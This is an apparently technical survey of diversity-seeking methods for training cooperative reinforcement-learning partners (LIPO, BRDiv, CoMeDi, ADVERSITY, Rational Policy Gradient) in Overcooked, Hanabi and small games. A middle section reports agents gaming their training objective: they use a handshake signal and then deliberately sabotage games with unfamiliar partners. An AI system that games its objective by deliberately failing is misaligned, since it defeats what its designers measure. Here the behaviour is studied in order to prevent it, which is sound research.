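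The task reward discourages acting at random where the choice matters. In the landmark game, an agent that chooses at random meets its own copy only a quarter of the time. But where an action has no effect on the score, acting at random earns the full bonus with no penalty, so extra entropy tends to gather in the choices that matter least. A large enough bonus also outweighs the task reward. In Counter Circuit with $\alpha = 0.04$, Zhao and colleagues found an entropy of 1.791, almost the maximum of $\ln 6$, and the agents delivered no soup. Over 400 steps at that weight, an agent acting at random collects a bonus of about 29 points, while a soup is worth 20.

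They used weights of 0.01 in most kitchens and 0.04 in Forced Coordination. The table shows the entropy they measured with no bonus and with these weights, alongside the divergence that Zhang and colleagues later measured in two populations of eight agents.

| Layout | Entropy, no bonus | Entropy, with bonus | Divergence, fictitious co-play | Divergence, maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
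| Cramped Room | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1.12 | 1.14 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.97 | 1.46 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The bonus changed entropy only slightly in four kitchens, and in Coordination Ring entropy fell. Entropy rose by far the most in Forced Coordination, but the maximum-entropy population there was less diverse than one made from ordinary seeds. Two of its eight agents were near duplicates, with a divergence of 0.005. This is what one would expect if the extra entropy came from individual agents acting more randomly. However, the two teams trained their populations separately, so the match could be a coincidence.

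A measure that counts only differences between agents closes this loophole. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the action probabilities in each situation as the bonus, leaving out the individual entropies. Another method, known as ADAP, is built on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, give its penalty as the average, over situations and pairs of agents, of

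$$\exp\!\big(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1(s)\,\|\,\pi_2(s))\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The penalty is 1 for identical agents and approaches 0 as they separate. If one agent goes left with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, it is 0.92. With 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.01, and pushing the two further apart gains almost nothing. The exponential thus removes the problem of unlimited growth.

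### Two routes to the same soup

The main objection to these formulas is that none of them includes the score. Sarkar and colleagues describe two pairs of Overcooked players that divide the work identically, with one cook fetching the onions and the other serving, but walk different routes. A member of one pair could replace its counterpart in the other without any loss, yet their actions differ at almost every step, so a statistical measure rates them as entirely different. A designer who maximises such a measure may get many pairs that walk to the pot differently but all share the work in the same way.

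The differences can be even smaller. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023), a later paper by a team including Lupu and Cui, gives the example of a humanoid robot that is supposed to learn different styles of walking but can instead maximise the measure by wiggling a finger at some point in the episode.

The same thing can happen in the landmark game. Four agents could all go north for nine rounds and then each go to a different landmark in the tenth. Each scores 10 with its copy, and their divergence over whole trajectories is $\ln 4$, the same as for four agents that stay at different landmarks throughout. The best response is to go north every time and guess in the last round, which scores 9.25 on average. The follower, which is the best response to the four fixed agents, has the same average, so the two populations are equal in both divergence and best-response score. With a partner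 that always goes west, however, the follower scores at least 9, while the agent that goes north scores at most 1, from a lucky guess in the last round.

A low $\gamma$ would expose this trick, since the agents differ in only one round out of ten. It would not help with the two cooks, whose routes differ throughout. When Zhao and colleagues tested Trajectory Diversity in Overcooked with $\gamma$ set to 0, 0.5 and 1, they got the best results with the human proxy at $\gamma = 1$, which offers no protection against small gestures.

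One response is to compare the states that agents bring about instead of their actions. In *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement*, Szot, Jain and colleagues (2023) simulated pairs of robots that tidy a house or set a table. A robot can move its arm in many ways to pick up the same bowl, so they considered action-based measures a poor fit. They instead rewarded partners when a second network could identify them from the history of states. Their cooperator succeeded 35% more often with unseen partners than one trained by population play. This approach ignores differences in action that don't affect the state, but a different walking route does affect it, so the cooks would still count as different.

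### What a cheap measure is good for

Sarkar and colleagues grant that statistical measures are simple to compute. The measures need only the agents' action probabilities in situations that have already come up, while a table of cross-play scores requires new games for every pair. Nor does anyone have to define a convention or specify which features of the game are interchangeable. Trajectory Diversity is the harder of the two methods to train with. Zhao and colleagues point out that its updates depend on ratios of whole-trajectory probabilities, which can vary without bound. They avoid this problem by working with single actions.

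A stronger argument is that supposedly trivial differences between partners may give the cooperator useful practice. Lupu and colleagues wanted varied partners to lead the cooperator into situations that self-play never produces, and Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the cross-play gap in Overcooked to such situations. A partner who merely takes a different route can create some of them. The objection that these differences are trivial assumes that the cooperator has already learned they are harmless.

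Random partners also provide this kind of practice, so the success of the entropy bonus is hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues describe partners trained with the bonus as dropping onions in odd places and moving less predictably than those trained without it. Their ablation removes the whole bonus, so it doesn't show whether the cooperator gained from partners that act differently from one another or from partners that are erratic.

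In Coordination Ring, the agents' direction of travel is the convention, but in a roomier kitchen the same difference in direction may not affect the score. The action probabilities look alike in the two cases, and only the score distinguishes them. Sarkar and colleagues therefore propose pairing agents from different conventions and counting the conventions as different only if the score drops.

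## Variety as incompatibility: minimising cross-play scores

Designers can use cross-play scores to train partners as well as to test them. Two conventions are compatible if their players score about as well when mixed as they do with their own teammates, and incompatible if they score much worse. Designers can therefore create variety by training partners to score well with their own teammates and badly with everyone else's.

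Suppose three pairs of cooks have each learned to run the same kitchen. In pair A, cook 1 fetches onions and cook 2 serves. Pair B divides the work the same way but walks different routes. In pair C, cook 1 serves and cook 2 fetches onions. The table gives invented scores, in soups per game, for every combination of a cook 1 and a cook 2.

| | Cook 2 from A | Cook 2 from B | Cook 2 from C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
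| Cook 1 from A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Cook 1 from B | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Cook 1 from C | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Pairing A with B makes one fewer soup, because the cooks sometimes get in each other's way. When either is paired with C, both cooks fetch onions or both wait to serve, so no soup gets made. The table, known as a cross-play matrix, directly shows this contrast, which a statistical measure can miss.

### LIPO

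Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, turned this idea into a training method, LIPO. Each member $\pi_i$ of the population learns to maximise

$$J(\pi_i,\pi_i)-\lambda\,\max_{j\neq i}J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$$

The training objective for each member is its self-play score minus $\lambda$ times its cross-play score with the most compatible other member. If the two players have different positions in the game, the cross-play score includes both ways of assigning the two members to those positions.

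With pair A already in the population and $\lambda = 0.5$, pair B is worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 and pair C is worth 10. Even a version of C that made only six soups would beat B. LIPO can therefore keep a convention that self-play would abandon for a better one. However, Rahman and colleagues warn in their work on minimum coverage sets that a badly tuned weight can produce incompetent partners, with whom no cooperator could do well.

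The objective uses the highest cross-play score because an average would hide duplicates. In a population of eight, an agent that scores 10 with an exact copy of itself and 0 with each of the other six has an average cross-play score of 10/7, or about 1.4, but its highest is 10.

Charakorn and colleagues prove that incompatible policies cannot be similar, so they use incompatibility as a proxy for variety. The reasoning behind Zhao and colleagues' guarantee for human partners shows why something like this must hold. If a new teammate gives every action nearly the same probability as the old one did, and returns are never negative, the pair must keep at least a small share of its score. If the pair scores below that share, the new teammate must act differently from the old one. This bound is as loose as the guarantee. In a 400-step game, losing half the score proves only that some action probability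 differs by more than 0.17%. Policies that behave differently can also be compatible, as pairs A and B are.

Training a population to be incompatible excludes pair B, although practice with another route might still help a cooperator. LIPO therefore has an optional term that encourages such variation. Each agent receives a random number $z$, and a second network is trained to predict $z$ from what the agent sees and does. The agent earns a bonus when the prediction is accurate, so it learns to behave differently for different values of $z$. The bonus raises a lower bound on the mutual information between $z$ and the behaviour, which is the amount that the behaviour reveals about $z$. The self-play and cross-play terms still apply, so these variations tend to stay within one convention.

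Charakorn and colleagues tested LIPO in a version of the landmark game in which two players move across a plane and try to meet at one of four landmarks. Four agents from a single run covered all four landmarks, while four independent runs would cover about 2.7 on average. The extra term wasn't needed for this coverage, but giving it a small weight made the paths to each landmark more varied. In this game, a variant of it and two one-round matrix games, LIPO found more solutions than the methods it was compared with. It was also better at finding solutions with lower rewards than the best one, as the arithmetic for the clumsy pair C would suggest.

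The LIPO experiments also used a version of Overcooked with several recipes. The project page describes eight agents from one run. Two prefer tomato and carrot salad, two prefer chopped lettuce, one prefers chopped onion, and one prefers tomato and lettuce salad. Another makes chopped lettuce or chopped tomato, and the last makes any single-ingredient dish. The list suggests some duplication, although agents with the same favourite recipe may still divide the work differently. Even so, cooperators trained with LIPO populations coped better with new partners than those trained with the alternatives.

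*n-LIPO* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2025) extended the method to larger teams, whose members learn to be compatible with one another and incompatible with other teams. It found several ways of winning StarCraft battles, even though each battle has only one goal.

### BRDiv

LIPO builds a population of pairs, each consisting of agents that play well together. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, separate the two roles. Their method, BRDiv, trains $K$ partners together with $K$ best responses, one for each partner. Let $C_{ij}$ be the return when partner $i$ plays with the best response to partner $j$. Training maximises

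$$\sum_i C_{ii}+\sum_{i\neq j}(C_{ii}-C_{ij})+\sum_{i\neq j}(C_{ii}-C_{ji})$$

Each diagonal entry appears once in the first sum and $K-1$ times in each of the others, while each off-diagonal entry appears once in each of the last two. The objective therefore simplifies to

$$(2K-1)\sum_i C_{ii}\;-\;2\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}$$

BRDiv minimises all cross-play scores equally, while LIPO minimises only each agent's highest one. Suppose a population has seven members and room for one more, and two candidates have the same self-play score. The first scores 10 with one member and 0 with the other six, while the second scores 2 with all seven. LIPO favours the second because its highest cross-play score is 2 instead of 10. BRDiv favours the first, even though it nearly duplicates one member, because its cross-play scores add up to 10 instead of 14.

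BRDiv also gives more weight to playing well. With four partners, each diagonal entry has a weight of 7 and each off-diagonal entry a weight of −2. In a later comparison on a small grid, Rahman and colleagues found that LIPO's partners sometimes wandered away from the corner they were heading for and took longer to reach it than BRDiv's.

BRDiv aims to avoid "superficial differences", meaning differences between partners that the same best response can handle. It was tested in three games, including Cooperative Reaching and Level-Based Foraging. In Cooperative Reaching, two players score by meeting in one of four corners, two of which are worth 1 point and two 0.75. In Level-Based Foraging, both players must lift each of three objects together, so they have to agree on one of six orders. The cooperator could use all the trained partners and their best responses.

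In these two games, cooperators trained with BRDiv partners did significantly better with unseen partners than those trained with partners from independent runs, from Trajectory Diversity at five settings of its discount $\gamma$, or from a method that rewards partners for being recognisable. The populations' BRDiv values also correlated with the cooperators' scores with unseen scripted partners, at 0.77 in Cooperative Reaching and 0.80 in Level-Based Foraging. These correlations are better evidence for the measure than the average scores, because they compare individual populations.

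BRDiv had no such advantage in the third game, a cooking task in which the scripted partners could do only part of the job. BRDiv's own pairs finished the dish in 17 to 20 steps, so the cooperator had never practised with slow partners. The populations that prepared it better came from the statistical methods, and their pairs took at least 30 steps and sometimes well over 100. Their members put an item down and picked it up again, or stopped working, and the cooperator learned to finish the job alone. Rahman and colleagues concede that BRDiv cannot produce partners of varied skill, since its objective pushes all of them towards near-perfect play. Fictitious co-play gets this variety from its checkpoints.

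BRDiv also no longer outperformed the other methods in Cooperative Reaching when the scripted partners followed the cooperator instead of choosing a corner themselves. BRDiv's training partners each headed for a set destination, like the fixed partners in the landmark game, so the cooperator had no need to learn to lead.

### The nearest-neighbour bound

Sarkar and colleagues give a formal reason for lowering cross-play scores. Let $D$ be a population of conventions. For each stranger, find the convention in $D$ that scores highest with that stranger, and average these best scores over everyone the cooperator might meet:

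$$S(D)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim D_{\text{test}}}\Big[\max_{\pi^*\in D}J(\pi^*,\pi)\Big]$$

This is the nearest-neighbour score. $D_{\text{test}}$ is the probability distribution over the conventions that strangers follow. We add a convention $\pi_n$ to a population $D_{n-1}$.

1. For any stranger $\pi$, the best available score was $\max_{\pi^*\in D_{n-1}}J(\pi^*,\pi)$. Adding an option cannot lower a maximum, so no stranger's best score falls.
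2. If the stranger follows $\pi_n$ itself, the enlarged population contains a matching teammate, and the best score is now at least $s$, the new convention's self-play score.
3. Before, the best score with that stranger was $x$, the new convention's highest cross-play score with any existing member. The gain is therefore at least $s-x$.
4. Let $p$ be the probability of meeting such a stranger. Counting only this gain, and ignoring any gains with other strangers, gives

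$$S(D_n)\ \ge\ S(D_{n-1})+p\,(s-x)$$

Suppose the population in the landmark game goes north, east and south, and strangers are equally likely to go to any of the four landmarks. The nearest-neighbour score is 7.5. A west-goer scores 10 in self-play and 0 with the existing members, so adding it raises the score by at least 10/4 = 2.5, to the maximum of 10. A real cooperator could not reach 10, because the nearest-neighbour score assumes the agent knows from the start which convention to use. The follower, which has to find out, scores 9.25.

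The bracketed expression in the bound is LIPO's objective with $\lambda = 1$, except that here each new member is compared only with earlier ones. But the objective omits the probability $p$, which the argument depends on. If nobody would ever play the new convention, $p$ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee, however low the cross-play scores are. An agent that deliberately spoils games with strangers, the subject of the next section, would have very low cross-play scores and a $p$ close to zero.

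Leaving out $p$ can also rank useful conventions in the wrong order. Suppose half of all strangers follow a convention that scores 10 in self-play and 8 with the existing population. Adding it guarantees a gain of 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 1 point. Another convention scores 10 in self-play and 0 with the existing population, but only one stranger in a hundred follows it, so adding it guarantees a gain of 0.01 × (10 − 0) = 0.1. Without $p$, the calculated gain is 10 for the rare convention and 2 for the common one. Rahman and colleagues later showed that some conventions that score fairly well with others may then never enter the population.

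Under its literal definition, $p$ is almost always zero, because no stranger will match a trained network's action probabilities exactly. The argument still holds if $p$ is redefined to include every stranger with whom the new convention does better than the old population by at least some margin $g$. The gain is then at least $p \times g$. But estimating $p$ still requires some knowledge of the strangers, which cross-play scores within the population don't provide.

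*Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) raises the related objection that LIPO and similar methods create partners without regard to how the cooperator is learning, which limits the range of partners they cover.

### One at a time or all together

LIPO and BRDiv train all members of a population at once. When one member changes its convention, its cross-play scores with the others change, so their training objectives shift too. Sarkar and colleagues train members one at a time and freeze each before starting the next, and they report more stable training. A designer can also add members later without changing the existing ones. However, a frozen member can't change its convention, even if that would allow a better combination of conventions across the population.

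Cross-play takes a lot of computation. If a self-play agent needs $b$ episodes for each update, Loo and colleagues calculate that LIPO needs $b \times m$ with $m$ agents in the population, since each agent must play with all the others. Building a population of eight one by one takes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 batches of episodes per round of updates, compared with eight for independent runs. A population of 32 takes 528 batches, compared with 32. Sarkar and colleagues also train a separate network to estimate the return for each mixed pairing in each direction, which makes 56 networks for eight agents.

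Loo and colleagues reduced the number of real episodes needed for training by using a world model, a network that learns to predict how the game unfolds. Agents practise mostly in games simulated by the model, and each update needs only $b$ real episodes, regardless of population size. The resulting agents were also more incompatible than LIPO's. Averaged over the five standard Overcooked kitchens, they delivered 12.4 soups in self-play and 0.4 in cross-play, compared with 9.0 and 1.3 for LIPO.

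Each cooperator did better with new partners of the kind it had trained with, so greater incompatibility did not make a population better for training in general. With new LIPO partners, a cooperator trained on the world-model population delivered 4.88 soups, while one trained on a LIPO population delivered 5.66. With new world-model partners, the cooperator trained on the world-model population delivered 6.62 and the one trained on a LIPO population delivered 4.88.

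The compute needed to train eight incompatible partners could instead train 36 ordinary self-play agents. In the landmark game, that many runs would almost certainly cover every landmark. Minimising cross-play scores is more useful when self-play almost never finds a particular convention.

Sarkar and colleagues built a game of this kind, Blind Bandits. In the version they tested, two players each choose left or right three times without seeing the other's choices. They earn one reward if player 1 starts with left and player 2 finishes with left, which is true of 16 of the 64 possible combinations. They earn a different reward for only one combination, in which player 1 starts with right, player 2 finishes with right, and the other four choices are left.

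Self-play nearly always settles on one of the sixteen compatible combinations. When Sarkar and colleagues trained two agents with ADAP, the statistical penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, both nearly always settled on one of the sixteen too, since they could act differently without leaving that group. With a cross-play penalty of weight 1, a second agent gains nothing by choosing one of the sixteen, because its cross-play score cancels its self-play score. The lone combination outside the sixteen keeps its full value, and the second agent consistently found it.

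In another test, 25 people played with the trained agents in two Overcooked kitchens. In Cramped Room, people delivered 4.28 soups per game with a cooperator trained on a population with minimised cross-play, compared with 3.36 with one trained on an ADAP population and 3.68 with a self-play agent (p < 0.01 for both comparisons). In Coordination Ring, the scores were closer, at 2.48, 2.24 and 2.08 respectively. The theory suggests that the gaps should be larger in Coordination Ring, because conventions matter more there.

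Cramped Room is one of the two kitchens where Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap between self-play and cross-play. Yet the LIPO agents that Loo and colleagues trained there delivered 9.0 soups with their own teammates and only 2.4 with one another. It is also unclear whether these agents found clashing conventions that ordinary training never reaches or learned to fail on purpose.

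## When low cross-play scores come from sabotage, and the remedies

Suppose an agent scores 100 in self-play and 95 with the most compatible agent already in the population, and training subtracts half the cross-play score. Its objective is 100 − 47.5 = 52.5. The agent could raise this by finding a new convention, but sabotage is easier. It opens each game with an unusual action that its own teammate has learned to answer. If its partner answers correctly, the two play as before; otherwise, the agent ruins the game. The extra action lowers the self-play score to 98, and the sabotage lowers the cross-play score to 0. The objective rises to 98, although the agent has no new strategy for the task. A genuinely new convention that scored 97 in self-play and 0 in cross-play would have a lower objective of 97.

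The opening action is called a handshake. Self-sabotage is ruining the shared task because the training objective rewards low joint scores. With these numbers, a handshake is worthwhile as long as it loses fewer than 47.5 points.

In the landmark game, an agent can use a handshake without losing any points with a copy of itself. Suppose the population contains a north-goer, and a new agent opens at east. If its partner is there too, it goes north for the other nine rounds. If not, it avoids the landmark its partner chose in the previous round. It scores 10 with a copy of itself and 0 with the north-goer, exactly like an agent that always goes east. A cooperator can average 9.5 with the north-goer and this saboteur by opening at east and then always going north. This cooperator has learned the saboteur's handshake, but it scores only 1 point with a partner that always goes east. A cooperator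 trained with a real east-goer would have scored at least 9 with that partner.

Sarkar and colleagues describe a handshake in Overcooked. One cook puts a plate down in an unusual place. The teammate it trained with picks the plate up, while any other partner keeps fetching onions. If the plate stays where it is, the cook sabotages the game, for instance by doing nothing until the end. Playing well in self-play doesn't determine what an agent does in the many situations it never reaches there, so a network can learn both the handshake and the sabotage with almost no loss in its self-play score.

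Sabotage is even easier in Hanabi, where a team that loses three lives scores nothing. An agent only has to play three cards it knows are unplayable.

### Hiding the partner's identity

A handshake is useful only if an agent can work out from the game so far whether training currently rewards a high score or a low one. ADVERSITY, the method introduced in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, takes that knowledge away. It trains a new agent to be incompatible with one fixed agent, the repulser. On each of the new agent's turns, the algorithm does the following:

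1. The agent chooses an action, given everything it has seen.
2. The algorithm draws a partner for this step only. With probability $\lambda$ it is the repulser, and otherwise it is a copy of the agent.
3. A belief model, a network that guesses hidden cards from the history of the game, deals the agent a possible hand. If the partner is the repulser, the model assumes that the repulser took all the earlier actions. If the partner is a copy, it assumes that an earlier version of the new agent took them.
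4. The algorithm tries the action in this imagined game, and the partner replies. Points count in the agent's favour with a copy and against it with the repulser.
5. The real game continues with the action from step 1.

Suppose a colour hint marks a playable card in the new agent's convention and a useless card in the repulser's. Playing the card then earns a point in one imagined game and fails in the other, and training rewards both outcomes. The agent cannot tell the two games apart, so it acts the same way in both, and the low cross-play score comes from a real difference in what the hint means.

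Training runs through seven levels, each using beliefs from the level below. At the first level, the model assumes that all earlier actions were random, so a hint means only what it literally states. This assumption comes from off-belief learning, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, and keeps agents from inventing private codes. The probability $\lambda$ starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.08 per level until it reaches zero. The last levels therefore train without the repulser, but it still influences them through the beliefs from earlier levels.

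The team trained agents against four repulsers. For comparison, they used a simplified form of LIPO in which each whole game is either self-play or cross-play. They counted how often an agent played a card when it could tell from earlier hints that the card was unplayable.

| Repulser | Score with repulser, simplified LIPO | Score with repulser, ADVERSITY | Unplayable cards per game, simplified LIPO | Unplayable cards per game, ADVERSITY |
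| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers number hints | 0.00 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Prefers colour hints | 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Imitates human players | 0.00 | 7.48 | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| Off-belief learning | 0.00 | 9.07 | 2.04 | 0.09 |

Both methods produced strong players that scored about 24 points in self-play. The ADVERSITY agents were hardly worse than an ordinary off-belief agent, which plays about 0.06 unplayable cards per game with its own copy. The comparison agents had learned to sabotage games with anyone but their own teammate, and played 1.57 unplayable cards per game even with partners they had never trained against.

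The ADVERSITY agents developed different conventions. Those trained against the agent that prefers number hints consistently used colours to mark playable cards, and three separate runs scored 24.09 with one another. Runs trained against the off-belief agent were much less compatible, scoring 8.33 with one another. The team intended these agents as test partners for other researchers and did not train a cooperator with them.

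The method needs hidden information because step 3 has to find a second explanation for what the agent has seen. A Hanabi player cannot see its own cards, so several different games could have produced the same observations. In Overcooked, players can see that nobody picked up a plate, and no self-play game may be able to produce that situation. ADVERSITY also requires players to take turns and to see each other's actions. Its main reported limitation is the amount of computation it needs.

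### Mixed-play

Sarkar and colleagues wanted a remedy for games in which everything is visible. If an untouched plate gives cross-play away, they reasoned, training should also include games in which the plate is untouched and cooperation still pays. They call this mixed-play. Each mixed-play episode has two phases:

1. The program draws a random time step. Until then, it picks each player's action at random from either the new agent or the most compatible older one. None of this counts towards training.
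2. From that step on, both players follow the new agent's policy, and training rewards them for a high score as in ordinary self-play.

The full method, CoMeDi, trains one agent after another. With $\pi_n$ for the new agent, $\pi^*$ for the most compatible older one and $J_M$ for the score in the second phase, it maximises

$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha\,J(\pi_n,\pi^*)+\beta\,J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

For the agents from the start of this section, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, if the second phase covers half the game on average, the original agent earns about 50 points in that phase, for a total of 102.5. The saboteur mistakes the strange state for a failed handshake and earns nothing, so its total stays at 98. The agent with the genuine new convention earns about 48.5, for a total of 145.5, the highest of the three.

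A small game called Balance Beam shows the effect of $\beta$. Two players stand on a line of five places. Twice per game, both must move one or two places left or right, and they score a point if they land on the same place. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. Sarkar and colleagues hand-coded two simple players, one that prefers to meet on the left and one that prefers the right. The first trained agent scored 1.37 points out of 2 with the right-preferring player but only 0.38 with the left-preferring one, so a useful second agent would play well with the left-preferring one.

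| $\beta$ | Self-play | Cross-play with first agent | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Score with left-hand player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

Without mixed-play, the second agent sometimes jumped off the line when it met the first. It also lost points in self-play, apparently because of its handshake. At $\beta = 1$, it copied the first agent's moves exactly in 24% of games. The best setting lies between these two. Its cross-play score is higher than that of the agent trained without mixed-play, so a designer who chose the agent with the lowest cross-play score would have missed the best one.

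In Blind Bandits, the second agent found the rare rewarded combination without mixed-play. Players in that game cannot see each other's actions, so handshakes are impossible, and Sarkar and colleagues turned mixed-play off by setting $\beta$ to 0.

In Overcooked, the same 25 people who tested the cooperator from plain cross-play minimisation also played with one from CoMeDi. In Coordination Ring, they delivered 3.68 soups per game with the CoMeDi cooperator and 2.48 with the one trained without mixed-play. In Cramped Room, they delivered 4.72 and 4.28. Eight other people averaged 3.25 with a human expert in Coordination Ring. CoMeDi's lead over the expert was barely significant (p = 0.045), but its lead over every other agent was highly significant in both kitchens (p < 0.001). Results were less consistent in tests with two agents that Carroll and colleagues had trained. CoMeDi beat the version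 without mixed-play in eight of ten pairings of partner and kitchen, and lost once each in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from removing sabotage. In Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi cooperator delivered 5.36 soups when paired with its own copy, against 3.06 for the cooperator without mixed-play, so it was already much better at the task. Mixed-play also gives agents practice in unfamiliar kitchen states, which helped even the self-play agents of Gessler and colleagues. The cooperators also had no sabotage to copy, because they learned by imitating the population's self-play games while practising with their own copies. A self-play game can include a handshake, but not the sabotage that follows a failed one.

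Sarkar and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise which of the eight conventions a situation belonged to. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 people played closest to the first, the ordinary self-play convention. Three played closest to the eighth and two to the third, and nobody kept to one convention throughout. In Cramped Room, most people played closest to the fifth, so the later conventions were useful with real people, at least in that kitchen. The cooperator had no memory, so it could drop a convention halfway through a game. One player complained that the AI sometimes broke the flow.

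Mixed-play fails if agents can repeat a handshake without losing reward. Suppose each cook could ring a bell at every step, with no effect on the cooking. After the switch to the second phase, two copies of the same agent would recognise each other by the bell and start cooperating, and they could still sabotage anyone who rang it differently. Sarkar and colleagues suggest removing such signals from the game or penalising agents for using them.

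### Practice from simulated states

Mixed-play adds episodes to a method that already needs many. Loo and colleagues count one more batch of episodes per update for CoMeDi than for LIPO. Their world model reduces the number of real episodes needed and can also replace mixed-play. It simulates self-play from states in recorded cross-play games, so an agent can practise cooperation from any point of a cross-play game, whereas a mixed-play episode has only one switching point.

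Training the first agent and the model takes a total of 20 to 80 million real game steps in the five standard kitchens, and each later agent takes 2 to 4 million more. Loo and colleagues also warn that a learned model may bias agents towards the states it predicts well.

They tested for sabotage in the landmark game on a plane, with a boundary added. An agent that leaves the area ends the game, so leaving is an easy way to ruin it. In this test the simulation used the game's exact equations. They trained eight agents with each method and counted the share of cross-play games that ended early:

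| Method | Cross-play games ended early | Self-play score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIPO | 59% | 2.1 |
| CoMeDi | 9% | 30.7 |
| Simulated self-play from cross-play states | 1% | 21.5 |

Most of CoMeDi's failures came from its eighth agent, which left the area in 57% of its games. A higher mixed-play weight might have removed the remaining sabotage. Loo and colleagues used a weight of 0.25 here, while Sarkar and colleagues recommend 1 with the same cross-play weight of 0.5.

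In the kitchens, Loo and colleagues took a wide gap between self-play and cross-play as a sign of diversity. Their agents in Asymmetric Advantages delivered 18.3 soups in self-play and 0.8 in cross-play, while CoMeDi's delivered 11.2 and 6.8. Ordinary self-play agents show no gap in that kitchen, so sabotage is a possible explanation. The boundary test can't rule out sabotage in the kitchens, where a learned model replaced the exact equations and there is no equally obvious sign of sabotage to count.

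Removing sabotage didn't lead to better cooperators in these experiments. Averaged over three kinds of unseen partner, the cooperator trained with the world-model population delivered 5.80 soups, compared with 5.66 for the one trained with LIPO's population and 5.11 for the one trained with CoMeDi's. When 40 people played 20 games each with these cooperators, all three achieved similar scores overall, but they differed with people who had unusual habits. Compared with the other two, the cooperator from the world-model population had the smallest drop from its own average with people who rarely handled plates (0.4 soups) and the largest with people who rarely fetched onions (1.3 soups).

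These results conflict with the user study by Sarkar and colleagues, where mixed-play made a large difference. This may be because the cooperators learned in different ways. Loo and colleagues trained theirs by having them play with the population, so a saboteur wasted some of the cooperators' practice but gave them nothing to imitate.

### A game with one move

ADVERSITY, mixed-play and simulated self-play all keep agents from knowing when sabotage would be rewarded. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that this is not enough, because agents can sabotage without that knowledge. In their example, player X picks a row, player Y picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

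| | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a designer wants two pairs that play well together and badly with each other. The sensible answer is A with C and B with E, since both pairs score 1 and both mixed pairings score 0. But if the first pair's player Y switches from C to D, its own pair still scores 0.9, and the mixed pairing of B with D falls to −1. With a cross-play weight of 0.25, the objective rises from 2 to 1.9 + 0.25 = 2.15, even though D scores worse than C against both A and B, so no player trying to score well would choose it.

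The sabotage in this game involves no handshake. Each player moves once and sees nothing beforehand, so there is no observation to disguise. Mixed-play has no later state to start from and can at most add weight to ordinary self-play. This game shows that hidden actions rule out handshakes but not other sabotage, whereas Sarkar and colleagues regard mixed-play as unnecessary when players can't see each other's actions.

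The example depends on the weights, since D is favored over C only if the cross-play weight is above 0.1. Lowering the weight would remove the sabotage here, but training might then miss conventions that take a higher weight to find. The argument also fits ADVERSITY less well than CoMeDi, because ADVERSITY's last levels set $\lambda$ to zero, which removes any reward for choosing D over C. In a game with no history, however, this would also remove any incentive to avoid the repulser's convention. Lauffer and colleagues tested CoMeDi in larger games but did not test ADVERSITY.

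### Rational Policy Gradient

Their own remedy is to look for diversity only among rational policies. They call a policy rational if it is a best response to at least one policy that a partner could follow.

In the matrix game, suppose X picks A with probability $a$. Y then expects $a$ from C, $1.9a - 1$ from D and $1 - a$ from E. C is best if $a$ is above one half, and E is best if it is below. D is always worse than C by $1 - 0.9a$, which is at least 0.1. The condition therefore excludes D and leaves the sensible answer.

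Checking a neural network against every possible partner is impossible, so Rational Policy Gradient builds the condition into training. Each agent gets a training partner of its own, called a manipulator. The agent learns only to score well with its manipulator and never receives a reward for low scores. The manipulator is the one that pursues diversity, and it can do so only by changing how it plays, which changes what the agent learns. One round of training has four steps:

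1. The program copies the agents and lets each copy take one or more learning steps with its manipulator.
2. It pairs the updated copies with themselves and with one another, and computes the diversity objective from their scores.
3. It works out how a small change in each manipulator's play would have changed that objective, and adjusts the manipulators accordingly.
4. The real agents take one learning step with the adjusted manipulators.

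Let $\theta_i$ be the network weights of agent $i$, $\varphi_i$ those of its manipulator, and $O$ the diversity objective. With a single look-ahead step, the first and third steps are

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_i} J(\theta_i,\varphi_i) \qquad\qquad \varphi_i \leftarrow \varphi_i + \eta'\,\nabla_{\varphi_i}\, O(\theta_1',\dots,\theta_n')$$

where $\eta$ and $\eta'$ set the size of the steps. The manipulator affects $O$ only through $\theta'$, so its gradient has to pass through the agent's own learning step. In the matrix game, a manipulator might raise $O$ by getting its agent to play D, but no way of playing makes D the most rewarding column. It can lead the agent to C by playing A, or to E by playing B. After training, the designer discards the manipulators and keeps the agents.

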